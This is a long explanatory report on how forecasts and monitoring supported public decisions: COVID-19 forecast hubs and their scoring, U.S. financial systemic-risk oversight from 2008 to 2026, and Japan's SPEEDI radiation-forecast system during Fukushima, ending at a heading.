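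Quantiles make the cost-loss rule easy to apply. Suppose a state has 2,000 beds for COVID-19 patients, and opening a temporary ward is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing more than 2,000 is above 10%. An official can then open the ward whenever the 0.9 quantile for the number of beds needed is higher than 2,000. The method works only if outcomes exceed the 0.9 quantile about one time in ten.

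At first the Hub averaged the models' values at each quantile, but one absurd forecast can distort an average. If five models predict 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 6,000 deaths, their mean is 1,980, about twice what four of the five predict, while their median is 1,000. In late July 2020 the Hub switched to the median, which also meant its staff no longer had to vet the models by hand each week. Reich explained that the Hub could not ask public health officials to defend an ensemble that "exploded" because one or two models had gone wrong.

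The staff also tried giving more weight to models that had done well recently. For deaths, the more complex ensembles were slightly more accurate on average, but their performance varied more. The Hub kept the simple median as its main method in the first years and ran a weighted version alongside it.

### The weighted interval score

The Hub needed a score that worked with quantiles and rewarded forecasters for stating their uncertainty honestly. It used the weighted interval score, where lower is better. Bracher and colleagues explain the score in detail.

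The calculation starts with a single interval from l to u. Let α be the probability that the forecast places outside the interval, which is 0.5 for a 50% interval. The interval score is then

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

The first term penalises a wide interval, and the second penalises a miss. Misses cost more when a forecaster claimed to be nearly certain, because α is then small. The full score combines K such intervals with the error of the median, m, when the outcome is y:

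WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × IS over all K intervals] ÷ (K + ½)

Suppose a model's median forecast is 100 deaths, its 50% interval is 80 to 120, and 150 people die. The median is off by 50. The interval is 40 wide and the outcome is 30 above its upper end, so the interval score is 40 + 4 × 30 = 160. With only one interval, the weighted interval score is

(0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 160) ÷ 1.5 = 43.3

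The result is in deaths, like an ordinary error. A forecaster who had simply predicted 100, with no interval, would have scored 50.

A second forecaster with the same median but a wider interval would have done better this time, and worse if 100 people had died.

| 50% interval | Score if 100 people die | Score if 150 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 6.7 | 43.3 |
| 60 to 140 | 13.3 | 36.7 |

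Forecasters therefore score best on average when they report the interval they believe in, without exaggerating or hiding their doubts. The Hub scored death forecasts on the median and 11 intervals, the widest of which was meant to contain 98% of outcomes.

The choice of score matters most when every forecast is badly wrong. Bracher and colleagues give an example in which 190 patients need hospital beds. One forecast is centred on about 60 beds and is very uncertain, and a second is centred on about 80 and is somewhat more confident. FluSight's logarithmic score favours the first because it gave a slightly higher probability to exactly 190. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, favours the second (88.9 against 105.3 in Bracher and colleagues' 2022 *Correction*) because its quantiles were generally closer to 190. A planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128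 beds ready with the second forecast and 118 with the first, so the weighted interval score is probably the better guide for hospitals.

### Good forecasts of deaths

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (2022), Estee Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models on 79 weeks of forecasts, from April 2020 to October 2021. They compared each model with a baseline that used last week's number of deaths as its median forecast and based its intervals on past weekly changes. They also adjusted the scores because some teams had forecast more difficult weeks and places than others.

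| Model | Weighted interval score relative to the baseline | Outcomes within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| IHME's later transmission model | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |

The ensemble's score was 39% lower than the baseline's. It was only slightly better than the best individual models, but an official in the spring of 2020 could not have known which models those would be. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble was the single most accurate forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in all 55 places, including every state.

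Some newcomers' models beat the baseline by a wide margin, including Karlen-pypm, from Dean Karlen, a physicist at the University of Victoria in Canada, and a model from a management consultancy. The influenza contests had been more useful for building a system to collect and test such models than for identifying who would forecast COVID-19 well.

The ensemble did worse when the epidemic changed direction. It tended to predict too few deaths when they were rising and too many when they were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell within its 95% prediction intervals. Across teams that forecast every state, the error was about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

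### Case forecasts and the surges they missed

Forecasts of cases should have been more useful than forecasts of deaths, because infected people usually test positive weeks before any of them die. Case forecasts were also much harder to make, because forecasters could use case counts to anticipate many deaths but had no routine data that provided similar warning of new cases.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. Only seven of the 22 models compared on states and territories beat the baseline. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of the states' case counts fell within the ensemble's 95% intervals, even for forecasts one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron variants spread. Models were more likely to predict a clear rise when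 cases were peaking than when cases were rising.

Case counts during a surge usually came in higher than the models predicted, so a state official following the cost-loss rule and waiting for the chance of a crisis to reach 10% would have acted too late. Forecasts also tended to be less accurate for small counties than for large counties and states, although local officials had to make many of the decisions.

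Wider intervals would have helped, but nobody found a reliable way to make them wide enough before a surge without making them too wide to be useful at other times. One team's model, LNQ-ens1, came closest. It combined three machine-learning models, which the team weighted by hand each week, and its 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so the model was never tested on two of the most difficult periods.

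The public scoring eventually changed what officials published. In September 2021 the Hub limited its main ensemble's case forecasts to one week ahead. On 22 December the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts because they were unreliable. In the last set it published, case counts in most places fell outside the 95% interval at every lead time. IHME's early forecasts had faced no such routine test. The CDC had found the problem in its own checks in November 2020, but it kept publishing case forecasts for another 13 months.

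### Whether the forecasts changed decisions

There is plenty of evidence that people saw the forecasts. The CDC posted them every week, and its director sometimes used them in public briefings. Journalists reported them, and the Hub's website had more than half a million views in its first two years. According to Lutz and colleagues, the CDC had used influenza forecasts before the pandemic in talking points, weekly summaries for its leaders and messages to the public.

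Decisions that officials would have made differently without the forecasts are much harder to find. The two large evaluations measured accuracy but did not examine whether predictions led any hospital to hire nurses or any governor to close restaurants. Lutz and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that data on the use of influenza forecasts were limited, and that the CDC was still working with state officials to find out who used them and how.

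Researchers could look for an effect by adapting Molina and Rudik's method for hurricanes. They could compare states where the ensemble predicted a wave accurately with similar states where it underestimated the wave, and check whether the second group ran short of hospital staff more often. This would be harder than for hurricanes because officials also had case counts, hospital reports and their own advisers, and because a state that responded well to a forecast would have changed the outcome used to score it.

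The Hub's forecasts were also poorly suited to some of the biggest decisions. Each team predicted what would happen under its own assumptions about future policy, and only seven of the 28 models of deaths explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change. A governor deciding whether to close schools needs one projection with the schools open and another with them closed. A sister project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, produced longer-term projections under different assumptions. The Forecast Hub's predictions were better suited to preparations that do not affect the epidemic, such as moving staff and supplies to the places that will need them.

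In *When are predictions useful?*, Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024) propose scoring forecasts by their usefulness, with a threshold that depends on the intended use. For example, if a hospital can absorb 20 extra patients without changing its plans, an error of 10 might not matter. Forecasters could use such a score to decide which errors to work on, but it would measure how useful a forecast could have been, not whether anyone actually used it.

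### After the emergency

The original Hub stopped accepting forecasts on 1 May 2024, according to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. By then the CDC had a permanent Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, announced in 2021 and opened in 2022. In late 2024 the agency started a new COVID-19 hub, which collects forecasts of hospital admissions.

FluSight returned in the 2021–22 season with improvements from the pandemic. Teams now forecast hospital admissions for laboratory-confirmed influenza, using data from a reporting system the federal government had built to track COVID-19. Hospitals had to report influenza admissions to that system from February 2022. Teams also now submitted their forecasts as quantiles, which were scored with the weighted interval score.

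*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, when teams had little past data on the new forecasting target. In the second season, 12 of 18 did. The ensemble ranked second and then fifth, with scores 18% and 23% lower than the baseline's (lower is better). Only one model, from Carnegie Mellon, beat the ensemble in both seasons.

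The ensemble still had trouble with sudden changes. Influenza arrived unusually early in the autumn of 2022, and weekly admissions rose sharply to 26,600 in early December. At their lowest that season, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained only 29% of outcomes one week ahead and 15% four weeks ahead. The forecasters had practised for years and had better data than before the pandemic, but a hospital that relied on their intervals during the steepest part of the rise would have prepared for too few patients.

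## Monitoring systemic financial risk before and after 2008

Before 2008, financial supervisors had no measure of systemic risk comparable to influenza forecasters' weekly counts of the illness they wanted to predict. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at some financial firms spreads and stops the financial system from working. Supervisors could examine a single bank in detail, but they could not see how its failure would affect other firms. After the crisis, Congress set up new bodies, data collections and annual tests to monitor this risk. Market turmoil in 2020 and a bank run in 2023 later tested these measures.

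### What supervisors could see before 2008

American examiners worked inside the largest banks and could ask for almost any document. Every bank also filed a quarterly "call report" on its loans, investments and debts. Feldberg (2020) explains in *Fixing financial data to assess systemic risk* that these reports were of limited use for spotting systemic risk because banks file them six weeks after the quarter ends and sort their assets into broad categories, such as construction loans for family homes. An examiner could learn how much a bank had lent, but not who would have to pay whom if house prices fell.

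Central banks did try to look at the whole system. The Bank of England, for example, had published a regular review of financial stability since 1996. But the review relied mostly on totals, which can hide a dangerous concentration of risk. Suppose ten banks each insure against mortgage losses with the same company. Each bank looks protected to its own examiner. Only someone who can see all ten contracts would notice that the insurer has promised more than it can pay.

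Banks had bundled American mortgages into securities and sold them on, and by 2005 most observers thought this had moved the risk to investors who could bear it. According to the Office of Financial Research's *2012 Annual Report*, few people had traced the risk to the firms that finally held it. International supervisors noted in 2005 that complex mortgage-linked products might concentrate losses in a few firms, but they were reassured because regulators, rating agencies and markets were watching those firms.

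Even if supervisors had asked the right question, they might not have received an answer. Feldberg points out that after years of mergers, Citigroup could not work out its own total exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers).

### Lehman and AIG

On Friday 12 September 2008, officials called the heads of Wall Street's largest firms to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to find a buyer for Lehman Brothers, a failing investment bank. The last serious bidder, Barclays, dropped out on Sunday, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday. Lehman had some 900,000 derivatives (contracts whose payments depend on the price of something else) spread across thousands of subsidiaries, and nobody had a full list of the firms on the other side of those contracts.

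The Office of Financial Research's *Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (2017) reports that many firms did not realise they were exposed to Lehman through its subsidiaries. The day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, a large money market fund that held its debt announced that the fund's shares were worth less than the dollar investors had paid, and people rushed to withdraw their money from similar funds.

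Without a map of these debts, officials could either rescue all of Lehman or let it fail and find out afterward who was hurt. A map would have let them estimate the damage beforehand and prepare loans for the firms that would suffer most. But it would not have solved every problem. Officials said Lehman had too little collateral for the Federal Reserve to lend to it legally, though some economists dispute this, and the United States had no procedure for winding down an investment bank gradually.

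AIG, the country's largest insurer, ran out of cash the same week. It had sold protection on mortgage securities through derivatives, like the insurer in the example above. It had also lent out its insurance subsidiaries' bonds, taken cash as security, and invested the cash in mortgage securities. When borrowers returned the bonds and wanted their cash back, AIG could no longer sell those securities. Feldberg attributes roughly two-fifths of AIG's 2008 losses to this lending. State regulators supervised the insurance subsidiaries and a federal agency supervised the parent company, but no one had added up the risks.

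Over the weekend, estimates of how much cash AIG needed kept rising. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion in return for almost 80% of the company. Officials had no reliable account of which banks would fail if AIG stopped paying, so they supported the whole company.

### How the 2009 stress test worked

By February 2009 the government had put capital into many banks and guaranteed much of their debt, but investors still didn't trust them. Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, explained in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that investors expected heavy losses and were unusually unsure how heavy they would be. The bank regulators decided to estimate the losses themselves and publish the results.

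| Date in 2009 | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 February | Regulators announce the start of the assessments |
| Early March | Banks submit their own estimates |
| 24 April | Regulators publish their method |
| 7 May | Regulators publish the results for each bank |
| 9 November | Deadline for banks to raise the capital they lack |

The test covered all 19 American-owned bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Regulators wrote two scenarios for the economy in 2009 and 2010. The baseline followed the average private forecast. In the "more adverse" scenario, unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010, and house prices fell by 22% in 2009 and another 7% in 2010.

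Each bank then estimated what it would lose and earn in both scenarios. Regulators supplied typical loss rates for the adverse case, such as 7–8.5% on ordinary mortgages and 18–20% on credit cards, and a bank that used a lower rate had to justify it with evidence. More than 150 examiners and analysts from three agencies spent ten weeks checking the estimates. They questioned managers, corrected optimistic assumptions and compared similar loans at different banks. They collected mortgage data from every bank in a standard format and ran the same statistical models on all of it.

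Finally, the regulators worked out how much capital each bank would have left at the end of 2010. Capital is the money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The regulators set two minimums, both measured against A, the bank's assets weighted by how risky they are. Broad "Tier 1" capital, T, had to be at least 6% of A, and common equity, E, the shareholders' part of it, had to be at least 4%. The extra common equity a bank needed was therefore

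shortfall = the larger of (6% × A − T) and (4% × A − E), or zero if neither is positive

Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and starts with $100 billion of Tier 1 capital, of which $60 billion is common equity. In the adverse scenario it loses $80 billion and earns $50 billion, so both measures fall by $30 billion. Its Tier 1 capital is still 7% of risk-weighted assets, which is enough, but its common equity is only 3%, so it has to raise $10 billion.

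According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion over two years in the adverse scenario. They would lose 9.1% on their loans, more than in any two-year period since 1920, including the Depression. Almost all of them had enough Tier 1 capital, but ten were short of common equity, by a total of $185 billion. Since the end of 2008 these ten had covered about $110 billion of the gap by selling assets, restructuring their capital and earning more than expected, which left $75 billion to raise.

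Regulators normally keep their examinations of banks secret. This time they published the estimated losses and the shortfall for every bank by name, so that investors could check the figures against their own.

### Whether the test restored confidence

Some observers had warned that publishing the stress test results would backfire. A year later, Bernanke (2010), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, reported that nearly all of the banks with a capital shortfall had filled it with money from private investors. Together, the 19 banks had added more than $200 billion in common equity, and their average ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets had risen from 6.7% to 8.5%. Another regulator, the OCC (2010), recalled in a speech that talk of nationalising the banks had faded. Both agencies had run the test, so they had an interest in calling it a success, but the banks did raise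 the capital.

Share prices provide a more independent check. In *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*, Morgan, Peristiani and Savino compared the banks' share prices around the announcements with what general market movements would predict. Investors had already largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares did worse at banks with larger capital gaps than investors expected. The test therefore gave investors new information, and a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2011), concluded that it may have helped to quell the panic.

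There is good evidence that the test produced information and capital, but weaker evidence that it ended the panic. A study of this kind cannot show how long the panic would have lasted without the test. Bank shares had been recovering since early March, two months before the results, and the Federal Reserve greatly expanded its bond purchases that month. The rally that followed the results had faded by 11 May, according to InvestmentNews' *Bernanke*, although four of the healthiest banks announced the same day that they would sell shares to help repay the government. Bank lending was still shrinking a year later.

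The accuracy of the 2009 bank stress test is hard to judge because its adverse scenario was not meant as a forecast. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, slightly worse than the 8.9% in the scenario. Even so, by the end of that year the banks had suffered only about 40% of the loan losses projected for 2009 and 2010, and had earned about 60% of the projected revenue.

### Why ten weeks was enough

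The regulators improvised the scenarios, the comparison across banks and the decision to publish, but they already had nearly everything else. Examiners were working inside the banks, knew the managers and had the legal right to see the banks' data. Bernanke doubted that outsiders could have done the same analysis without that access. Some of the mortgage models were already in routine use. Investors knew the 6% minimum for Tier 1 capital because regulators already used it to decide whether a bank was well capitalised.

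The same staff could not have run such a test on AIG in the summer of 2008. No federal agency had examiners who understood both its derivatives and its insurance subsidiaries, so AIG would have had to explain its business from the beginning. The actual test came more than five months after Lehman failed. Regulators had ten weeks to run it because other people had already prevented a collapse with emergency loans and guarantees, acting in September and October with much less information.

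Public money mattered as much as analysis, because the Treasury had promised to supply capital to any of the 19 banks that could not raise it privately. An investor who read that a bank was $10 billion short knew that the bank would get the money from either private investors or the Treasury. Without that promise, the same announcement might have started a run.

European regulators ran their own test in July 2010 and found that only seven of 91 banks fell short, by a total of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of the country's banks. Like the American test, the European one used scenarios and published its results, but it was less severe and no common fund backed it.

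### What Congress made permanent

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried to ensure that supervisors would not have to improvise again. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of the main regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, to watch for risks that cross agency boundaries. It also required regular stress tests. In the 2012 round, the Federal Reserve tested 19 firms against a scenario with 13% unemployment, a 50% fall in share prices and a further 21% fall in house prices, according to beSpacific's *Speech by Federal Reserve Chairman Bernanke on fostering financial stability* (2012).

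The Office of Financial Research (OFR), inside the Treasury, was meant to supply the council with data and analysis. The idea came from a group of academics who met at a conference in February 2009 and concluded that regulators had lacked the data to foresee the crisis. According to Carrier Management, one of them pitched it at a Washington think tank that June as a National Weather Service for financial storms, with up-to-the-minute data on transactions. Hurricane forecasters test themselves on hundreds of forecasts a year, but when the OFR compared 11 measures of financial stress in its 2012 report, it had only four crises to try them on, in 1929, 1987, 1998 and 2008. It also found that gaps in the data limited the measures.

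One of the OFR's first projects addressed the confusion over Lehman's subsidiaries. The office helped lead an international effort to give every firm that trades in financial markets a unique code, the legal entity identifier. A bank that records these codes with its contracts can add up everything one group of companies owes it, even if the contracts are with dozens of subsidiaries. More than three million firms had codes by 2025. In the United States, the derivatives regulator required them, but as of 2020 other agencies were reluctant to give up their own systems.

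Other parts of the OFR's work went badly at first. Its first major study, in 2013, suggested that asset managers such as BlackRock might pose risks to the financial system. The industry called the study inaccurate, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates asset managers, thought it showed little understanding of the business. Even Senator Jack Reed, who had drafted the language creating the office, said it had to improve. The office also struggled to hire, because an economist who could earn about $200,000 at the Federal Reserve would get less than $120,000 at the OFR.

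Other regulators were slow to share data too. The OFR needed nearly two years to get the Federal Reserve's figures on repos, short-term loans in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day. Agencies are legally required to protect confidential data, but they also have less admirable reasons for withholding it. Feldberg quotes Randal Quarles, a Federal Reserve governor: "The more data is shared, the more people will have an opinion".

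### The Treasury market in March 2020

When COVID-19 began to spread in the United States, investors sold American government bonds, which they normally buy when they are frightened. Prices swung sharply, and dealers struggled to find buyers in a market usually considered the world's safest.

According to Feldberg, officials could not answer basic questions as this happened, such as who was selling billions of dollars of Treasury bonds, who had borrowed too much through repo, or who would lose money if those borrowers failed. Broker-dealers had to report their trades but banks did not, and information on hedge funds was limited. The data were worst for repo loans arranged directly between two firms, without a central clearing house to record them. Runs in this part of the market had helped to destroy the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008. The OFR and the council had tried to address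 the gap as early as 2012, and nine bank holding companies had taken part in a voluntary pilot in 2015. The agencies then collected data only on centrally cleared repo, which they could get from a single company.

The Federal Reserve restored order despite the missing data by buying more than $1 trillion of Treasury bonds within about a month and promising, for the first time, to buy corporate bonds. Because it could buy on this scale, it did not need to know who the sellers were. Missing data probably did less harm than in 2008, when nobody had such a simple remedy for Lehman. Feldberg argues that better information might have allowed a more targeted response, which is plausible but hard to test.

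Researchers are still working out what caused the selling of bonds in March 2020. One theory blames a rise in the "haircut" on repo loans, the gap between the value of the bonds a borrower hands over and the cash it receives. With a haircut of 2%, a hedge fund with $1 million of its own can hold $50 million of bonds. If frightened lenders raise the haircut to 4%, it can hold only $25 million and must sell the rest, which pushes prices down and may frighten lenders again. *The Surprising Stability of Hedge Fund Repo Haircuts*, a Federal Reserve note (Neamtu, 2026), tested this theory on data from centrally cleared loans. Knab (2026) reports in *Margin spiral myth Fed data show repo haircuts for hedge funds* that haircuts for hedge funds stayed flat in March 2020. If so, regulators would do better to look elsewhere for the cause of the selling. But this evidence came more than six years after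 the event, and it doesn't cover loans outside the clearing house.

### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Supervisors had plenty of data on Silicon Valley Bank before it failed on 10 March 2023. The bank took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth only about $80 per $100 once new bonds pay 4%, because buyers can get the higher rate elsewhere. The bank's public annual report showed that by the end of 2022, after rates had risen, it had about $15 billion in losses on bonds that it carried in its accounts at their original value, and total equity of about $16 billion.

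About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money if they doubted the bank. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve's review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr and published that April, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had done too little about the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2021 examiners had criticised its planning for a loss of deposits. In 2022 they began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, but had not finished it when the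 bank collapsed. According to the review, supervisors had come under pressure in earlier years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

Of the six parts of decision support, the Federal Reserve had data, trained people and a channel to senior officials, but no agreed threshold. An examiner could record that the bank was too exposed to rising rates, but no rule set how much exposure would force the bank to sell bonds or raise capital, or by what date. Each further step required more argument and evidence, and delay was easy to defend while the bank remained profitable.

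The annual stress tests didn't help, because the bank's first was not due until 2024. Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2018 and 2019. The bank might well have passed an earlier test, because the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed falling interest rates, and the 2009 test on which the programme was modelled had deliberately left out the risk of a run. The Federal Reserve later added "exploratory" scenarios to cover some of these omissions, but their results do not directly affect how much capital a bank must hold, according to FedFin's *New Fed Stress Tests are a lot Like the Old*.

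The OFR had also been watching interest rates. Three days before the failure, its staff posted an article on the office's *Blog* about five risks for regulators to watch in 2023. They wrote that tighter monetary policy had raised risks the year before. A general warning like this could be correct and still not give an examiner in San Francisco grounds to act against a particular bank.

### The Office of Financial Research since 2017

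The first Trump administration narrowed the OFR's role to answering requests from the council and the Treasury. *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026) reports that the office's staff fell from 210 to 152 in fiscal 2018 and that it lost another 40 positions soon afterwards. The Biden administration rebuilt the office, which had 205 employees by January 2025.

During those years the OFR filled the gap in the repo data. After a second pilot in 2022, it ordered firms with large repo exposures to report their directly arranged loans every day, starting in late 2024, according to the Office of Financial Research's *About Us*. The new data revealed more than $5 trillion of lending beyond the $7 trillion that regulators could already see. The OFR has reported that hedge funds held $2 trillion of Treasury bonds at the end of 2025, almost three times as much as five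 years earlier. If the selling of March 2020 happened again, officials would have a much better idea of who had borrowed what, though they got this information some 16 years after Bear Stearns collapsed. International work is further behind. Wood (2026), in *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots*, reports that data-sharing rules still hamper efforts to deal with threats in government bond markets.

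The second Trump administration then cut the Office of Financial Research again. By September 2025, resignations and other departures had reduced it to 109 employees, and in March 2026 the Treasury announced layoffs. The office's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* gives the figures below, with staff measured in full-time equivalents over the whole year.

| Fiscal year | Spending ($ million) | Staff |
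|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 70.5 | 111 |
| 2023 | 98.9 | 134 |
| 2024 | 119.1 | 162 |
| 2025 | 100.5 | 189 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 85.5 | 72 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 62.0 | 72 |

Almost all of the drop in spending between 2026 and 2027 comes from the end of one-off costs such as severance pay. The office also shut down a platform, opened in 2023, where regulators could analyse data together.

Republican critics in Congress say that the OFR duplicates work the regulators can do. They tried to remove most of its funding in a 2025 bill, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong there. The office's supporters reply that the government never gave it a fair chance. Regulators withheld data, the Treasury gave it little support, and it has had no Senate-confirmed director since 2022, as Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* notes. In Government Executive's *A federal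 office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026), one employee said that the administration did not want an early warning system. Cutting the office's budget does not reduce the federal deficit, because fees on large financial firms fund it.

A shortage of resources explains only some of the weaknesses of the Office of Financial Research (OFR). It had roughly 185 employees in 2013 and a budget of about $78 million, and it left some of its powers unused. By the end of 2020, it had never subpoenaed data from a financial company. Its published performance measures include how promptly it answers the council's requests and how many of its monitors are up to date. It usually scores between 98% and 100% on these, but none of its measures compares its warnings with what happened later. After 15 years, nobody outside the government can point to a crisis that the OFR predicted or a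 decision that it clearly changed.

Under the cost-loss rule, the Office of Financial Research (OFR) could justify its budget by reducing expected crisis losses only slightly. Suppose a crisis that costs the economy $1 trillion has a 5% chance of happening in any year. The average loss is then $50 billion a year, and an office that costs $120 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by a quarter of 1%. The OFR's benefit might be that large, but the office has not measured it, and without a track record it had little evidence to offer legislators who thought it was useless.

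The case for the OFR is much stronger as a collector of data. Its figures on cleared repo help the New York Fed calculate a benchmark interest rate used across the financial system. It has also collected data on $5 trillion of loans that no other agency had covered. The two divisions that do most of the work of checking and processing these data had 97 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, and the 2026 budget leaves them with 32.

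## Fukushima in 2011, where a prediction system existed and was not used

No rule obliged Silicon Valley Bank's examiners to act on their warnings before the bank failed, but the Japanese government's manual for nuclear emergencies required officials to base their discussions of how to protect residents on forecasts from a computer system called SPEEDI. An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on 11 March 2011, and SPEEDI produced a forecast every hour from that afternoon. Over five days the government gave four orders to evacuate or stay indoors, and the prime minister, Naoto Kan, saw none of the forecasts.

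### How SPEEDI worked

SPEEDI stands for System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information. Japan's atomic research institute began designing it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States, and had a basic version by 1984 (Misawa and Nagamori, *System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information Network System*, 2008). In 1986 it passed to the Nuclear Safety Technology Center, which ran it for the science ministry. The Associated Press reported in August 2011 that it had cost 11 billion yen, or about $140 million.

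The centre kept SPEEDI running day and night, with duplicate computers in case one broke down. By 2008 the system covered 43 nuclear sites. Dedicated lines linked it to ministries, local governments and 22 "off-site centres", the local bases from which officials would manage an accident. Officials practised with it in a drill in Fukushima Prefecture in 2008, and Kan led a drill at another plant in 2010 that also involved it.

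To make a forecast, SPEEDI first calculated the winds around a plant from national weather forecasts and local measurements. It then tracked simulated particles as the wind carried them over the terrain, added up the radiation dose they would deliver in each place, and drew the result as contour lines on a map.

The amount of radioactive material had to come from elsewhere. Instruments at the plant fed a second computer system, which estimated the release and passed the figure to SPEEDI. The dose at a given place is then

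D = Q₁d₁ + Q₂d₂ + Q₃d₃ + …

Here Q₁ is the amount that escapes in the first hour, and d₁ is the dose at that place from each unit that escapes in that hour. The weather and terrain determine d, and the reactor determines Q.

If Q is unknown, operators can set it to one becquerel (one radioactive decay per second) for every hour. The map then shows where the plume would go and which places it would affect most, but not whether anyone is in danger. It also can't show when the material will escape, which may matter as much as the amount. For example, if the wind blows out to sea in the morning and over a village in the afternoon, the material reaches the village only if it escapes in the afternoon.

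### The first five days

Reactor data stopped leaving the plant at 2:47 p.m., a minute after the earthquake, when the relay device that sent it lost power. Workers had tried to connect the device to a backup battery in November 2010, but their cable was too short and they never finished the job. Even if connected, the battery might have lasted only two hours, and the government's own data line also failed that afternoon. The disaster also disabled 23 of the prefecture's 24 radiation monitoring posts.

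*Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of the 2011 interim report by the government's Investigation Committee (ICANPS), reconstructs what officials did with SPEEDI. The centre switched the system to emergency mode at 4:49 p.m., nine minutes after the ministry asked, and began hourly forecasts that assumed a release of one becquerel an hour. Its dedicated lines to the prefecture and the local off-site centre were down, so staff sent maps by satellite fax and ordinary email.

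That evening ministers asked nuclear officials how large an area to evacuate. The officials recommended a 3 km radius, which matched international guidance and their own drills. Early the next morning the government extended the radius to 10 km, the limit of Japan's existing emergency planning zone. After an explosion at reactor 1 that afternoon, it extended the radius to 20 km. In its final report (2012), the Investigation Committee compared each order with SPEEDI's hourly forecasts.

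| Order | Who had to act | Where SPEEDI predicted the plume would go |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 9:23 p.m. | People within 3 km leave, and those within 10 km stay indoors | Out to sea until 5 a.m. |
| 12 March, 5:44 a.m. | People within 10 km leave | Out to sea until noon, then south, west and north-west to north by 6 p.m. |
| 12 March, 6:25 p.m. | People within 20 km leave | North at first, then mostly out to sea until the next morning |
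| 15 March, 11 a.m. | People 20–30 km away stay indoors | South-west, then west to north-west from 1 p.m. until 2 a.m. |

One forecast reached the prime minister's office. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 March, the nuclear regulator, NISA, obtained a forecast for reactor 1 based on an assumed release. NISA sent it to officials in the basement, warning that the assumption made it unreliable. They treated it as background material and did not report it to Prime Minister Kan, whose ministers met on the fifth floor before dawn to discuss the evacuation. NISA ran 45 forecasts with assumed releases by 15 March, and the science ministry ran another 38 by 16 March.

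In the town of Namie, about 400 people gathered at Karino Elementary School, just outside the 10 km circle, and many of them cooked and ate outdoors. A forecast issued at 3:53 a.m. on 12 March had shown the plume drifting across the town. Later that day buses took some of the evacuees to Tsushima, a district also in the plume's predicted path. About 8,000 Namie residents were in shelters there, and nobody told them to move farther away until 16 March. An opposition politician, Masako Mori, told the Associated Press that two other routes would have led away from the danger.

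The area north-west of the plant received its heaviest contamination on 15 March. At 9 a.m. the dose rate near the plant's main gate reached 11,930 microsieverts an hour, and the wind, which had been blowing towards the south, was beginning to turn towards the north-west. Many residents of Minamisoma, a city to the north, left for Iitate and Kawamata, while Namie moved its residents to a city farther inland. The Investigation Committee thought those who set out from about 3 p.m. onwards had probably travelled in the same direction as the plume.

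Monitoring teams did use SPEEDI. Prefectural staff consulted its maps from 12 March to decide where to take measurements. According to Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, the science ministry relied on a forecast when it sent a team to the north-west on 15 March. That evening the ministry's monitoring car measured 330 microsieverts an hour in Namie. At that rate, a person outdoors would have received a year's normal background radiation in about seven hours.

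### Publication on 23 March

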